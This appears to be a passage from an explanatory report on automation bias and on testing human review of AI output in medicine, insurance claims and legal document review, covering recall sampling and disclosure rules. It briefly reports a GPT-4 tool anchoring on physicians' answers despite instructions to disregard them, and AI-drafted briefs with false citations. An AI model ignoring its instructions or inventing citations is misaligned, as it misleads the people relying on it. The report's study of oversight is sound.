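Physicians were much harder to mislead. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that wrong advice did not mislead them. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the lead researcher's own department, more cautiously reports that the effect of wrong advice was much weaker but did not disappear. Physicians improved by 25.8% with the diagnosis alone and 17.7% with a written explanation. That difference wasn't statistically significant, so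 it is weak support for leaving explanations out. Explanations did make physicians' confidence a better guide to whether they were right.

Spitzer (2026) reports another experiment, in which explanations helped physicians, including radiologists, diagnose written cases with a language model's advice. They did 7.2% better when the model set out its reasoning step by step than when it gave no explanation, and 9.7% better than when it listed several possible diagnoses. Perhaps step-by-step reasoning is easier to check than a general justification. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* notes that people in the skin study often found vague explanations more convincing than specific ones, which is worrying because vague explanations contain little to check.

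First-pass reviewers fall somewhere between the lay people and the physicians. They have legal training, but on the first day they may know little about the industry or the dispute. If an explanation quotes the decisive sentence, they can look it up, but an explanation that says an email "reflects awareness of potential compliance concerns" mostly gives them a reason to agree. HospiMedica also reports that people relied on the AI more when they saw the explanation before making their own assessment.

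### The Redgrave expert's second look

The Redgrave study included a small test of how a language model's reasoning affects an expert's judgement about documents. The expert first coded the 1,000-document sample that served as the reference standard. He then looked again at 151 documents that he had marked not responsive and the tool had flagged as responsive, this time with the tool's reasoning and the passages it cited in front of him.

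He changed ten of the 151 to responsive, about one in 15. According to Cameron, he also moved six to borderline. He left the other 135 as they were.

Keeling, who co-wrote the study, presents the ten as responsive documents that the expert had missed, and points out that the expert stood by most of his original decisions. That shows the expert wasn't simply deferring to the tool, but rejecting 135 weak arguments doesn't prove that the ten he accepted were right. Cameron calls the result automation bias caught in real conditions, which goes too far in the other direction, because nobody knows which of the 16 changes were mistakes.

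The expert would change ten answers whether the tool's reasoning had shown him something he overlooked in ten responsive documents or had persuaded him to abandon ten correct judgments. Telling these apart requires knowing whether the documents really were responsive, and the study's only authority on that was the expert who had changed his mind. Cameron suggests adding an independent expert above the first. The second expert would need to judge the documents without seeing the tool's reasoning, which might otherwise persuade them both.

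The expert might also have changed some answers without help. The state archivist in Cormack and Grossman's earlier research often disagreed with his previous judgements of the same records. In a fair test, the expert would reread a random half of the disputed documents with the tool's reasoning and the other half without it. Only the difference in how often the expert changed an answer would be due to the reasoning.

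The expert also took a second look only at documents that the tool had called responsive and he had not. He didn't revisit the nine that he had called responsive and the tool had rejected, or any on which the two agreed. Cameron notes that, as a result, nobody knows whether the tool's reasoning would have led him to reverse a correct "responsive" call. A proper test would include cases where the tool is known to be wrong, as the diagnostic trials did, and measure how often the expert accepts its reasoning anyway.

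The choice of documents also affects the scores, because the expert reconsidered only documents on which he disagreed with the tool, so any change he made could only increase his agreement with it. If all ten changes count, the sample has 83 responsive documents, of which the tool found 74. Its recall rises from 87.7% to 89.2%, and its precision from 28.6% to 33%. The managed review's recall is between 57% and 69%, depending on how many of the ten its reviewers had accepted.

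Cameron draws a different conclusion from the same ten documents. If the changes were right, the expert had originally found only 73 of 83 responsive documents, or 88%, so his recall was about the same as that of the tool he was grading. Cameron calls the missing 12% a minimum, which is true only if the changes were corrections.

Cimplifi, which supplied the human reviewers, recommends using such tools for "expert augmentation", which means showing an expert the AI's reasoning to help with difficult decisions. This may well find documents that the expert would have missed. A team that does this should keep the expert's original answers as well as the revised ones and report the tool's recall against both, because the revised answers were influenced by the tool being measured.

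## Keeping the human check effective

The Redgrave expert read the tool's reasoning on 151 documents and rejected most of it. Patients have accused some American health insurers of relying on checks in which the person responsible read nothing.

### Approval without reading

Cigna, one of the largest of these insurers, uses a system called PxDx to pick out claims where the treatment doesn't match the diagnosis. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) reported, based on internal documents and interviews with former executives, that Cigna's doctors rejected claims without opening patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former company doctor said. Patients then sued. Their complaint alleges that doctors could deny claims in batches at about one a second, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial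 Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, a newsletter article critical of insurers. Cigna has replied that PxDx is simple code-matching software, not AI, and that it checks common, low-cost procedures after patients have had them, so nobody goes without care.

The suit against UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, which compares a patient with about six million others and predicts how many days of rehabilitation the patient should need. The family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man with a broken leg and ankle, says UnitedHealth stopped paying after about 19 days because of the tool's prediction. HEALTH CARE un-covered also describes internal documents from the subsidiary that built the tool. The documents set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, and staff who missed it risked discipline. If that is right, employees could lose their jobs for correcting the tool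 too often, and training them to think critically would have achieved little. UnitedHealth has said it uses the tool only as a guide to the care a patient may need, and bases coverage on Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan.

No court has yet ruled in either suit that the insurer broke the law. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota allowed the breach-of-contract claim against UnitedHealth to proceed. In March 2026 the court ordered the company to disclose how it built nH Predict and whether it meant the tool to replace doctors. The plaintiffs still have to persuade the court to treat the case as a class action. Cigna's patients asked a federal court in California on 30 October 2026 to approve a class of 3 million members (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

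The complaint in the UnitedHealth suit over nH Predict alleges that about 90% of appeals succeeded and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Social media posts often present the 90% figure as the tool's error rate. At the alleged appeal rate, patients would have appealed about two of every 1,000 denials. The other 998 could include few or many wrong denials, because patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The reversals are a good reason to investigate the tool, but they don't measure its error rate.

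Unchecked AI output has led to sanctions outside document review. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a federal case in California, special master Michael Wilner ordered two law firms in May 2025 to pay about $31,000 over a brief with false citations. A lawyer at one firm had used AI tools to write an outline, and the other firm worked the material into the brief without knowing where it came from. Wilner found that about nine of the 27 citations were wrong and that apparently nobody at either firm had checked them. Involving a second firm gave no protection, although either firm could have caught the errors by checking.

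### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

One way to make sure a reviewer thinks for herself is to hide the machine's label until she has recorded her own decision. She can change her decision after seeing the label, but she can't start from the machine's answer. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI systems that look for security flaws in software, cites earlier research in which cognitive forcing functions reduced people's over-reliance on AI.

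Whether physicians saw the AI's analysis before or after answering mattered less than one might expect in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 70 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group of 27 saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary reference sources, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI and revised or kept what they had written. Physicians who did not know the group assignments scored the answers.

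| | Average score | Time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physician alone | 75% | not reported |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI first, then physician | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% | not reported |

The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval, 1.7 points in favour of physician first to 7.6 in favour of AI first). On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group did 8.9% better, a difference less likely to be due to chance. The score for physicians alone comes from the first answers of the physician-first group, so some of that group's improvement may have come from looking at the case twice.

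These results are a weak argument against deciding first, because the researchers didn't plant any errors. The AI alone scored higher than the physicians alone, so a procedure that made physicians follow it more would usually raise their scores. Deciding first should help most when the AI is wrong, which the trial didn't measure separately. In the physician-first group, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after physicians saw the AI's analysis but fell in 12, about 8% of the total.

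Everett and colleagues also found that the AI anchored on the physicians' diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician went first, and in 3% when the AI went first. The AI had seen the physician's answers, and instructions to disregard them didn't always work. A document review can avoid this by having the machine label every document in advance and hiding the machine's and reviewer's answers from each other until the reviewer has finished.

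Answering first took the physicians about a minute longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. Six of the 43 physicians in that group departed from the procedure in at least one case, for example by pasting in the case without their answers. Without those six, the difference was 92 seconds and unlikely to be due to chance. Having the software enforce the order is therefore better than relying on instructions.

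Deciding first can add much more time in document review, where the label is supposed to save reading. If a full decision takes two minutes and confirming a label takes one, deciding first on the litigation team's 6,000 flagged emails takes 200 hours instead of 100. A team that doesn't have the time could decide first only where a mistake would do the most damage.

### Citing the exact passage

Citations are useful when checking an answer is much quicker than finding one. Suppose a court clerk needs the date of the last payment from a 55-page file. Searching takes three minutes, while opening a link and reading the passage takes 15 seconds. Even if one link in ten is wrong and she then has to search, she averages 33 seconds. The Los Angeles assistant, which links each recommendation to quotations from the file, saved students the most time on a fact of this kind.

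Easy checking may also help people rely on the machine more sensibly. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A team can therefore judge a citation feature by how much of the file a reviewer must reread to know whether the cited passage settles the question. If she has to reread most of it, the citation saves her little work and may only make the recommendation look better supported.

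A record that the clerk opened the link doesn't prove that she read the page. Even if she did read it, the citation will look correct when the file contains a later payment that the tool missed. Opening a few other pages at random wouldn't help much. If the tool cites five of the 55 pages, reading another five gives her only a 10% chance of finding the missed payment. Searching the whole file for "payment" would be a better use of her time, if the scan is readable. The tool could help by listing any pages it couldn't read.

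### Accuracy figures and coloured warnings

A reviewer can spend her time better if she knows which answers are likely to be wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accurate expectations of a system's performance among the possible remedies for automation bias. Qazi and colleagues tested a version of this idea in their 2026 follow-up to the earlier trial with planted errors.

Researchers randomly assigned 72 physicians, all with training in AI, to diagnose six written cases with or without a "nudge", a change in presentation meant to influence behaviour without restricting choices. For each case, the physicians could choose to open a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six. They prepared the recommendations in advance, so differences in how well physicians wrote prompts couldn't affect the result.

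Above each recommendation, the nudge showed physicians ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that the model makes mistakes. It also showed a confidence rating and a red, orange or green signal for that case. According to Qazi and colleagues' registry record, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each gave a confidence rating for the recommendation. The signal was red if their average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but under 100%, and green only at 100%.

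Reviewers who didn't know which group each physician was in scored those with the nudge 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9). This is good evidence that the nudge helped in the trial, where half of the advice was wrong. But its value in ordinary work depends on its separate effects when advice is wrong and when it is correct, and the abstract reports only the average over all six cases.

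If the nudge had no effect on the three cases with correct advice, it must have added 15.2 points on the other three. But coloured warnings could also make people doubt good advice. The table shows three combinations that would produce the reported 7.6 points, and what each would mean for a tool that is wrong on 8% of files.

| Effect when advice is correct | Effect when advice is wrong | Average effect if 8% of advice is wrong |
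|---|---|---|
| +2 points | +13.2 points | +2.9 points |
| 0 | +15.2 points | +1.2 points |
| −5 points | +20.2 points | −3.0 points |

A loss of only about 1.5 points on correct advice would cancel the benefit. A team considering such signals should therefore test them at its own tool's error rate, or at least measure the benefit and the loss separately.

The signals may also work less well on real errors than on the ones the researchers planted, which other models may have found easy to spot. When a model makes a real mistake, similar models may well make it too and give it a green light. A reviewer who checks less carefully because of the green light is then showing automation bias towards the signal. The trial also tested both parts of the nudge together, so it can't show whether the accuracy figure would have worked without the colours. This matters because both are quick to read, but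 the figure costs almost nothing to produce, while the colours require 18,000 extra assessments to rate 6,000 labels with three models.

### Planted errors with feedback

A team can test whether its reviewers catch mistakes by adding some on purpose. It takes documents that an expert has already judged, attaches wrong machine labels to them and mixes them into the queue. Reviewers learn soon afterwards which mistakes they missed. The best mistakes to plant are ones the tool has made before, because invented ones may be too obvious. The team should include both relevant documents labelled "not responsive" and irrelevant ones labelled "responsive", and it has to remove the false labels before it releases any documents.

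If one label in 50 is a planted error, a reviewer who handles 250 documents a day sees five planted errors a day and 50 in two weeks. At two minutes each, those 50 take her less than two hours. If she catches 35 of them, her catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 82%. That interval is narrow enough to show that she is checking some of the labels, but too wide to rank her against a colleague who caught 38.

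The medical experiments with planted errors measured automation bias but didn't test whether repeated feedback reduces it. The closest evidence comes from visual search, where bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare ones but also produced more false alarms. Reviewers should therefore also hear when they have overruled a correct label, or they may learn that disagreeing with the machine is safest. Planting errors also makes them more common than usual, so reviewers may be a little more alert during the test than they otherwise would be.

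### A second independent reader

In the gaze review, the lead and the assistants together missed far fewer eligible studies than either did alone. The second reader has to work without seeing the first reader's decision or the machine's label. Repeating the whole review doubles the reading time, but a team mainly worried about missed documents could give the second reader only those the first reader rejected.

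The litigation team's first-pass reviewers rejected 4,350 of the 6,000 flagged emails, including 360 relevant ones. A second reader would need about 36 hours to check all the rejected emails at 30 seconds each. If she recognises 80% of the 360 relevant ones, she recovers 288 and raises end-to-end recall from 72% to 86%. If she also wrongly accepts 5% of the irrelevant emails, the other side receives about 200 more of them. But if she interprets the request as the first reviewers did and overlooks the same relevant emails, the second review does not improve recall.

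A reader who receives only rejected emails knows what the first reviewer decided. The team can prevent this by mixing in some accepted ones, which takes a few more hours.

### Limits on files per hour

A limit on files per hour gives reviewers time to check but doesn't ensure that they do. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier studies had conflicting results on whether time pressure increases automation bias, and they suggest that the answer depends on the task. None of the experiments described here tested an hourly limit on document reviewers.

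A limit is still useful for ruling out impossible speeds. At 250 words a minute, a 500-word email takes two minutes to read, so a reviewer who decides 200 such emails in an hour can't have read them in full. A limit of 30 an hour would be reasonable if every email needs a full reading, and at that rate the 6,000 flagged emails would take 200 hours. But one limit doesn't suit every collection. A 55-page court file with 300 words a page takes over an hour to read, so staff who have four minutes for it need a checklist and a way to find the right pages, whatever the limit.

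A slow decision is weak evidence of careful review, because the reviewer may have left the document open while she did something else. The team could use the time records to identify suspiciously fast decisions, and use planted errors to test whether slower decisions are any better. Extra time won't help much if managers discipline staff for disagreeing with the tool, as the UnitedHealth plaintiffs allege.

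### What the law requires of the person who signs

The European Union's AI Act names automation bias in its rules for "high-risk" systems, which include some used in asylum and criminal proceedings. Article 14 requires the companies that develop these systems (providers) to enable the people overseeing them to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely too much on the output. Article 26 requires the organisations that use the systems (deployers) to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

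*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the provider's duty to support awareness of automation bias will be hard to enforce. Awareness is a state of mind, and people can rarely prove that automation bias caused a single bad decision. Even a series of decisions may not be enough evidence if people disagree about the right answers. The paper also warns that providers may treat the duty as a requirement to display a notice. Providers control the screen design and instructions, but deployers control workload, which also affects automation bias.

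Laux and Ruschemeier think Article 14 should require measures that reduce the bias, because the article says oversight must be effective. That seems right, since a course on evaluating AI output was not enough to protect the physicians in Qazi's first trial. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely mostly on expert witnesses, who could examine records such as the time spent on each decision. Tests with planted errors would provide stronger evidence, since they cover many decisions with known answers. But a provider worried about penalties might design a system that encourages reviewers to overrule it too often, which would harm people whose files the system had judged correctly.

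The duty doesn't apply yet because an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed it, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those in asylum cases, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120), in force since January 2025, regulates who makes the decision rather than what that person is aware of. Only a physician or another qualified clinician may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and they must consider the patient's own history and the recommendation of the doctor who requested the care. The rule on who decides is easier to enforce than a requirement of awareness, because a denial made without a clinician plainly breaks it.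 Proving that the clinician considered the history is harder, and the act sets no minimum time for the review. The act also wouldn't normally help patients like Lokken, because federal law governs private Medicare plans.

### How to spend 100 hours of checking

Suppose an insurer's AI recommends approving 5,000 claims and denying 1,000, and 8% of the recommendations in each group are wrong. The insurer has 100 hours of clinicians' time for review. The clinicians could spend one minute on each of the 6,000 claims, or five minutes on each of 1,200 claims, covering all the denials and a random 200 of the approvals.

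Suppose also that clinicians correct 30% of the mistakes with a quick look and 75% with a close reading, and that they wrongly overrule 2% of correct recommendations when hurried and 1% when not. These rates are invented for the example.

| | Quick look at 6,000 | Close reading of 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials corrected | 24 of 80 | 60 of 80 |
| Wrong approvals corrected | 120 of 400 | 12 of 400 |
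| Correct approvals turned into denials | 92 | 2 |
| Correct denials turned into approvals | 18 | 9 |
| Wrong denials at the end | 148 | 22 |
| All wrong decisions at the end | 446 | 419 |

The quick look corrects twice as many of the machine's mistakes but creates 110 new ones. It leaves more patients wrongly denied than the 80 there would have been with no check. Most of that harm comes from hurried clinicians rejecting good claims, which the insurer could prevent by letting them reverse an approval only after a close reading. Even then, 56 wrong denials would remain.

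Close reading costs the insurer more in claims, because it leaves 397 wrong approvals rather than 298. An insurer that cared only about the total number of mistakes would find little difference between the two plans, and if quick checks were slightly more accurate, they would be the better plan. But if a wrong denial does much more harm than a wrong approval, close reading is clearly better on these figures. California's rule is consistent with this, since it requires a clinician to consider each denial for medical necessity and has no such requirement for approvals.

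The insurer can plant errors in a small trial of each plan and replace the invented rates with the ones it measures. The result could well differ for short, simple claims, where one minute may be enough to read everything.

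## Testing whether a finished review missed too much

To estimate how many wrong decisions remain after a review, an insurer needs someone to judge a random sample of the finished decisions again. Planting errors shows only how often its clinicians catch them. Rechecking a random sample also works for emails, abstracts and court files, but it takes far more reading than most people expect when relevant documents are rare.

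### The test, step by step

The team first writes down what counts as relevant and what result would be good enough. It should do this before it sees any results, because afterwards it will be tempted to call whatever it got reasonable. For the litigation team, the target might be end-to-end recall of at least 80%, with the lower end of the 95% interval at 70% or above. No court rule sets this target, and a patent case that depends on a few technical documents may justify a higher one than a routine employment dispute.

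Next, the team draws a random sample, giving every document the same chance of selection. A sample of only the documents that matched the search terms can't show which relevant documents those terms missed.

Someone who took no part in the review then judges each sampled document without seeing the earlier decisions. She needs to know the case well, because even a low rate of false alarms can badly distort the estimate. Suppose the sample contains 1,500 discarded emails, of which three are relevant. If she wrongly marks one irrelevant email in 200 as relevant, she adds seven or eight false finds to the three real ones, and the machine's estimated recall falls from 90% to 73%. A second expert needs only a few minutes to recheck the ten or so emails she marked as relevant. Relevant emails that she overlooked are harder to find, but mixing some known relevant emails into the sample gives a rough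 idea of how many she misses.

The team then estimates recall, with an interval, and decides whether to stop. If the result falls short, the missed documents often show why. For example, if three missed emails all use the code name "Bluebird", the team can search for that name. After fixing the problem, the team has to test again on a new sample, because it has already corrected the errors found in the old one. It also can't keep drawing samples until one passes. If a review that falls just short has a 2.5% chance of passing each test by luck, it has a 22% chance of passing at least one of ten.

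### Testing the discard pile

The most common version of the test samples only the documents the machine discarded. The litigation team's discard pile holds 94,000 emails, and the team doesn't know that 200 of them are relevant. An expert reads a random 1,500 and finds three relevant ones, or 0.2%. Applying that rate to all 94,000 gives an estimate of about 190 missed emails. The machine found 1,800 relevant emails, so its estimated recall is 1,800 ÷ 1,990, or about 90%.

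That is very close to the truth, but the team can't know this from a count of only three. If the pile held only 40 relevant emails, a sample of this size would contain three or more about 2.5% of the time. If it held 550, the sample would contain three or fewer about as often. The 95% interval for missed emails runs from roughly 40 to 550, which means the machine's recall could be anywhere between about 77% and 98%, and a team that had promised 80% couldn't be confident it had achieved that.

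The table shows a typical result for three sample sizes, with reading time at 30 seconds per email.

| Discards sampled | Relevant emails found | Interval for missed emails | Interval for machine's recall | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 5 to 1,050 | 63% to 99.7% | 4 hours |
| 1,500 | 3 | 40 to 550 | 77% to 98% | 12.5 hours |
| 6,000 | 13 | 110 to 350 | 84% to 94% | 50 hours |

Quadrupling the sample roughly halves the width of the interval. With the largest sample, the expert would read as many emails as the machine flagged, which is hard to justify in most lawsuits.

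A sample that contains no relevant documents doesn't prove that recall is 100%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. If a sample of n discarded documents contains no relevant ones, reviewers can be 95% confident that the true share of relevant documents among the discards is below about 3 ÷ n. For a sample of 1,500, that limit is again 0.2%, or about 190 emails. The team could then claim recall of at least 90%, which is a good result, but a lot of evidence could still be missing.

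Sampling the discarded documents is usually even less informative in a systematic review. Suppose a team screens 12,000 abstracts, discards 11,000 and misses two of the 20 eligible studies. If somebody rereads a random 1,500 of the discarded abstracts, the sample has about a 75% chance of containing neither missed study. A better check is to look for studies another way, such as through the reference lists of the included articles. Figalová and colleagues used that kind of search to supplement their database searches for the gaze review. Any eligible study it finds whose abstract the team had rejected is a definite miss. The method probably overstates recall, though, because it favours much-cited studies, which are likely to be easier to recognise from their abstracts.

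### What the discard pile can't show

The figures so far cover only the machine's errors. Suppose first-pass reviewers then wrongly reject 360 of the 1,800 relevant emails, leaving the 1,440 in the earlier chain calculation. A test of the machine's discard pile still gives an estimate of about 200 missed emails. If the team calculates recall from that estimate and the 1,440 emails it is handing over, it gets 1,440 ÷ 1,640, or 88%. True recall is only 72%, but the calculation omits the 360 emails that reviewers rejected because they are in neither the sampled pile nor the production.

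The test result would hardly change if the reviewers were much worse. If they rejected half of the relevant emails they read, the other side would receive 900 of 2,000, or 45%, but the test would still give an estimate of 82%.

Sampling from the whole collection solves this problem. A random sample of 1,500 of the 100,000 emails would contain about 30 relevant ones, of which about 22 would be in the production. The estimated recall would then be 73%, which is about right. But because the estimate rests on only 30 emails, its confidence interval runs from 54% to 88%. An estimate accurate to within five percentage points either way would require about 310 relevant emails. Since only 2% of the collection is relevant, the expert would have to read more than 15,000 emails to find that many.

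Sampling each pile separately covers the whole collection with less reading. The litigation team could take 1,500 of the 94,000 emails the machine discarded, 500 of the 4,350 that people rejected, and 300 of the 1,650 it plans to hand over. The expert should read them shuffled together so that she can't tell which pile each came from. About 41 of the 500 rejected emails would be relevant, which suggests that reviewers wrongly rejected between 260 and 480 relevant emails in total. Combining the three piles gives recall of about 72%, with an interval of roughly 61% to 80%. A simple random sample of 2,300 emails would give an interval of about 57% to 84%.

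The separate samples also show where the review lost relevant emails. Here, people wrongly rejected nearly twice as many as the machine did, so the team should have someone reread the emails people rejected before it lowers the machine's threshold.

### A check that reported 100% recall

The managed review in the Redgrave study failed in much the same way. The team checked its work by sampling the documents it had set aside, and that sample indicated 100% recall. The expert's random sample, drawn from all 45,004 documents, put recall at 64%. Cameron considers this the result to remember because the team had correctly followed a long-established method that courts accept.

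Such a check could have found few of the missed documents. In Cormack and Grossman's reanalysis, reviewers had rejected 24 of the sample's 73 responsive documents, and the software had missed only two. If the check covered only documents that nobody had read, as is usual with active learning, it would have left out the 24 that reviewers rejected. Even with no errors, it would have counted 47 documents found and two missed, and reported 96% recall.

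Chance could easily account for the difference between 96% and 100%. By the expert's standard, fewer than 1% of the unread documents were responsive, so a sample of 100 would contain no responsive documents about 40% of the time. If first-pass reviewers also judged the check sample, they could have rejected any responsive documents in it for the same reasons as in the first pass.

First-pass errors can also spread through the software, because it learns from reviewers' coding decisions, as Relativity's *Assisted Review Active Learning Guide* explains. If a reviewer wrongly rejects a memo about sales visits to a pain clinic, the software may rank similar memos so low that nobody reads them. The software's own figures won't reveal the problem, because it treats the mistake as a correct answer.

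Cameron uses this feedback to explain why the check failed, but it probably contributed little in this case, since the software itself missed so few documents. The software had an easy task, though, because people read three quarters of the collection. If the team had stopped after reading a fifth, documents that the model had wrongly learned to rank low would have been more likely to stay unread.

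According to Cameron, the study states that the 64% reflects this team and set-up, not active learning in general. Keeling also warns against treating the results as a universal benchmark, because quality depends on the documents, the protocol, the validation design and the people in charge. Those limits on the 64% are fair, but the check would still miss the mistakes of any team whose rejected documents it leaves out. Cameron's conclusion that a test has to cover people and machine together seems right for any review in which people can overrule the software.

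### Extra tests for language models

#### Different answers on repeated runs

A sample tests only the labels from one run. Another run may label some documents differently, as the second GPT-5.4 run did in the gaze review. If a team tests one run and then repeats it, perhaps because new documents have arrived, the new labels are untested. Companies can also change the model behind a web service without telling users, as Figalová and colleagues point out. The team should therefore keep the labels it tested and draw a new sample if it changes the prompt, the model or the collection.

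To measure consistency, the team can run the model twice on a few hundred random documents and count the disagreements. If there are few, the labels are stable, but they may still be wrong. In the gaze review, the first GPT-5.4 run missed 55 eligible studies, and the second run missed 40 of the same studies. A person who read every record on which the runs disagreed would have recovered only the other 15.

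Reading a random sample of the excluded articles can set an upper limit on how many eligible studies every run missed, a number that comparing runs also can't reveal. If the gaze researchers had read a random 60 of the 209 articles they excluded and found none eligible, they could have been 95% confident that no more than eight of the 209 were eligible.

#### Different results for different kinds of document

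An overall recall figure can hide a category in which the model fails. Results varied by document type in the test of Relativity's language-model tool on 1,600 documents from a finished legal matter. Suppose the litigation team's 2,000 relevant documents were 1,800 emails and 200 spreadsheets, and the model found 94% of the emails but 34% of the spreadsheets. Its overall recall would be 88%, the same as in the Redgrave study. In a sample with 73 relevant documents, about seven would be spreadsheets, and the model would have found two or three of them. An expert might notice the pattern, but seven documents are too few to estimate recall for spreadsheets.

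If the spreadsheets matter, the team should sample them separately until it has found 30 or 40 relevant ones. It could do the same for scanned letters, chat messages and documents in other languages. Testing every category this way would cost too much, so the team should start with those where it has reason to expect trouble, such as scans with poor text recognition.

#### Summaries and chronologies

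The Redgrave study tested only yes-or-no labels. Cameron objects that lawyers also use the same software licence to produce summaries and chronologies for live cases, without comparable evidence that these are accurate. He sees no clear way to test them, because nobody has an answer key for a chronology. He also reports Maura Grossman's point that a citation shows that the tool looked at the right document, but not that its account of the document is correct.

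Cameron is right that a chronology's quality can't be measured by a single score, since two competent lawyers would include different events. But a team can still test parts of it. To check accuracy, a lawyer can compare a random sample of entries with their sources, including the date, who did what and whether a later document changes the account. If three of 60 entries are wrong, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 14%.

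To test for omissions, a lawyer who hasn't seen the chronology can read a random sample of the relevant documents and list the events she would expect it to include. If she lists 40 and the chronology has 34 of them, it includes 85% of what she considers important (interval 70% to 94%). A second lawyer should make her own list from the same documents, because an event on both lists is hard to dismiss as a matter of taste. The team should also check how important each missing event is, since a chronology may be usable without six routine meetings but not without the meeting where managers learned of the defect.

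In the most direct test, one group answers questions about the case from the summary, another answers them from the full file, and an expert scores the answers without knowing which group gave them. The heart-failure experiment worked roughly like this, but it could miss unexpected facts. To avoid that problem, whoever writes the questions should work from the full file, not from the summary or its template.

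### Who may see the figures

A team that runs these tests may never have to show the other side the results. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, LinkedIn told the plaintiffs in May 2026 that Relativity's language-model tool would make the final decision on whether each document was responsive, without a training set, and that people would check samples from each category of the tool's answers. The plaintiffs asked for more information, including elusion estimates, the error rate and the number of people checking the tool.

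The court refused at the end of June. *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (Peck, 2026) explains that the court treated the tool as a form of TAR and applied the existing rule on "discovery on discovery", meaning requests for information about how the other side searched. The rule requires a party to first show a specific deficiency. The plaintiffs named only one, that the tool would review 204,444 documents, and the court didn't consider that enough.

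#### For and against the rule

Without some such limit, every lawsuit could lead to a second dispute about the search. With an interval of 77% to 98%, for example, one party could say that nearly a quarter of the evidence is missing and the other that almost none is. Teams that read everything by hand have seldom had to publish an error rate, although they also miss a great deal. A duty to disclose test results could also discourage lawyers from testing, since they can't be forced to hand over a figure they never calculated.

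The main argument against the rule is that it requires the requesting party to have evidence of missing documents before it can see the figures that would reveal them. A production with 64% recall looks much like one with 90%, because the recipient sees only the documents produced. Ahmadia and colleagues write in the *Journal of Technology Law & Policy* that courts and opponents "rightly demand heightened verification" as lawyers come to depend on AI. Most of them work for Relativity, so support for verification comes not only from the plaintiffs' side. Similarly, in medicine, Cochrane and its partner organisations expect review teams to report fully any AI use that makes or suggests judgements.

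The objection is a good one, but a party can sometimes find a specific deficiency without the figures. For example, it may notice that nobody handed over a report mentioned in several emails. In *Deal Genius v. O2Cool*, a 2023 case in Illinois, running an extra search term over the discarded documents cast doubt on the elusion test. The *Schulte* plaintiffs had no comparable evidence and didn't show that LinkedIn's 25 search strings were inadequate, but the court still ordered both sides to discuss the strings within 21 days. That discussion could matter more than the tool's error rate if the strings exclude many relevant documents.

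Parties can also agree on disclosure in advance. WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026) advises anyone who wants such figures to write the requirement into the protocol for electronic documents before discovery begins. In litigation against Uber in 2024, the parties agreed that the company would disclose recall and richness, and argued only about the numbers behind them. Those numbers are worth asking for. The Redgrave team's figure of 100% would have reassured an opponent who received nothing else. To assess that figure, she would have needed to know which documents the team had sampled, how many, who judged them and what they found. Disclosing those facts costs almost nothing once a team has run the test, so expense is a much weaker objection to disclosing them than to providing a full account of the review.

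#### The lawyer's own duty

Rule 26(g) of the federal rules applies whether or not the opponent may see the figures. A lawyer must sign each response to a discovery request, which certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that the response complies with the rules. The rule sets no sample size or minimum recall. Cameron argues that a lawyer can't meet this duty with a tool's own measure of its work, and points to similar requirements in England and Wales.

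A lawyer who had relied on the Redgrave team's 100% would probably have had a good defence, since the method was standard. The method will be harder to defend now that the study has shown what it can overlook. A lawyer who leaves reviewers' rejections out of the sample should at least be able to explain why. The duty also gives her a reason to test even when nobody can demand the results, because without a test she knows little about how complete the production is.

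*Schulte* doesn't bind other federal judges, who may rule differently when a plaintiff brings better evidence. Prosecutors may also want more information than a civil opponent can obtain. An article on Mondaq notes that they often demand details of TAR protocols and ask probing questions about AI methods, while companies under investigation have fewer procedural protections than parties to a lawsuit. It advises lawyers to record the tool, workflow decisions and quality checks as they go. For a sampling test, that record should include how the team drew the sample, each judgement the expert made before seeing the machine's label, and any she changed afterwards.
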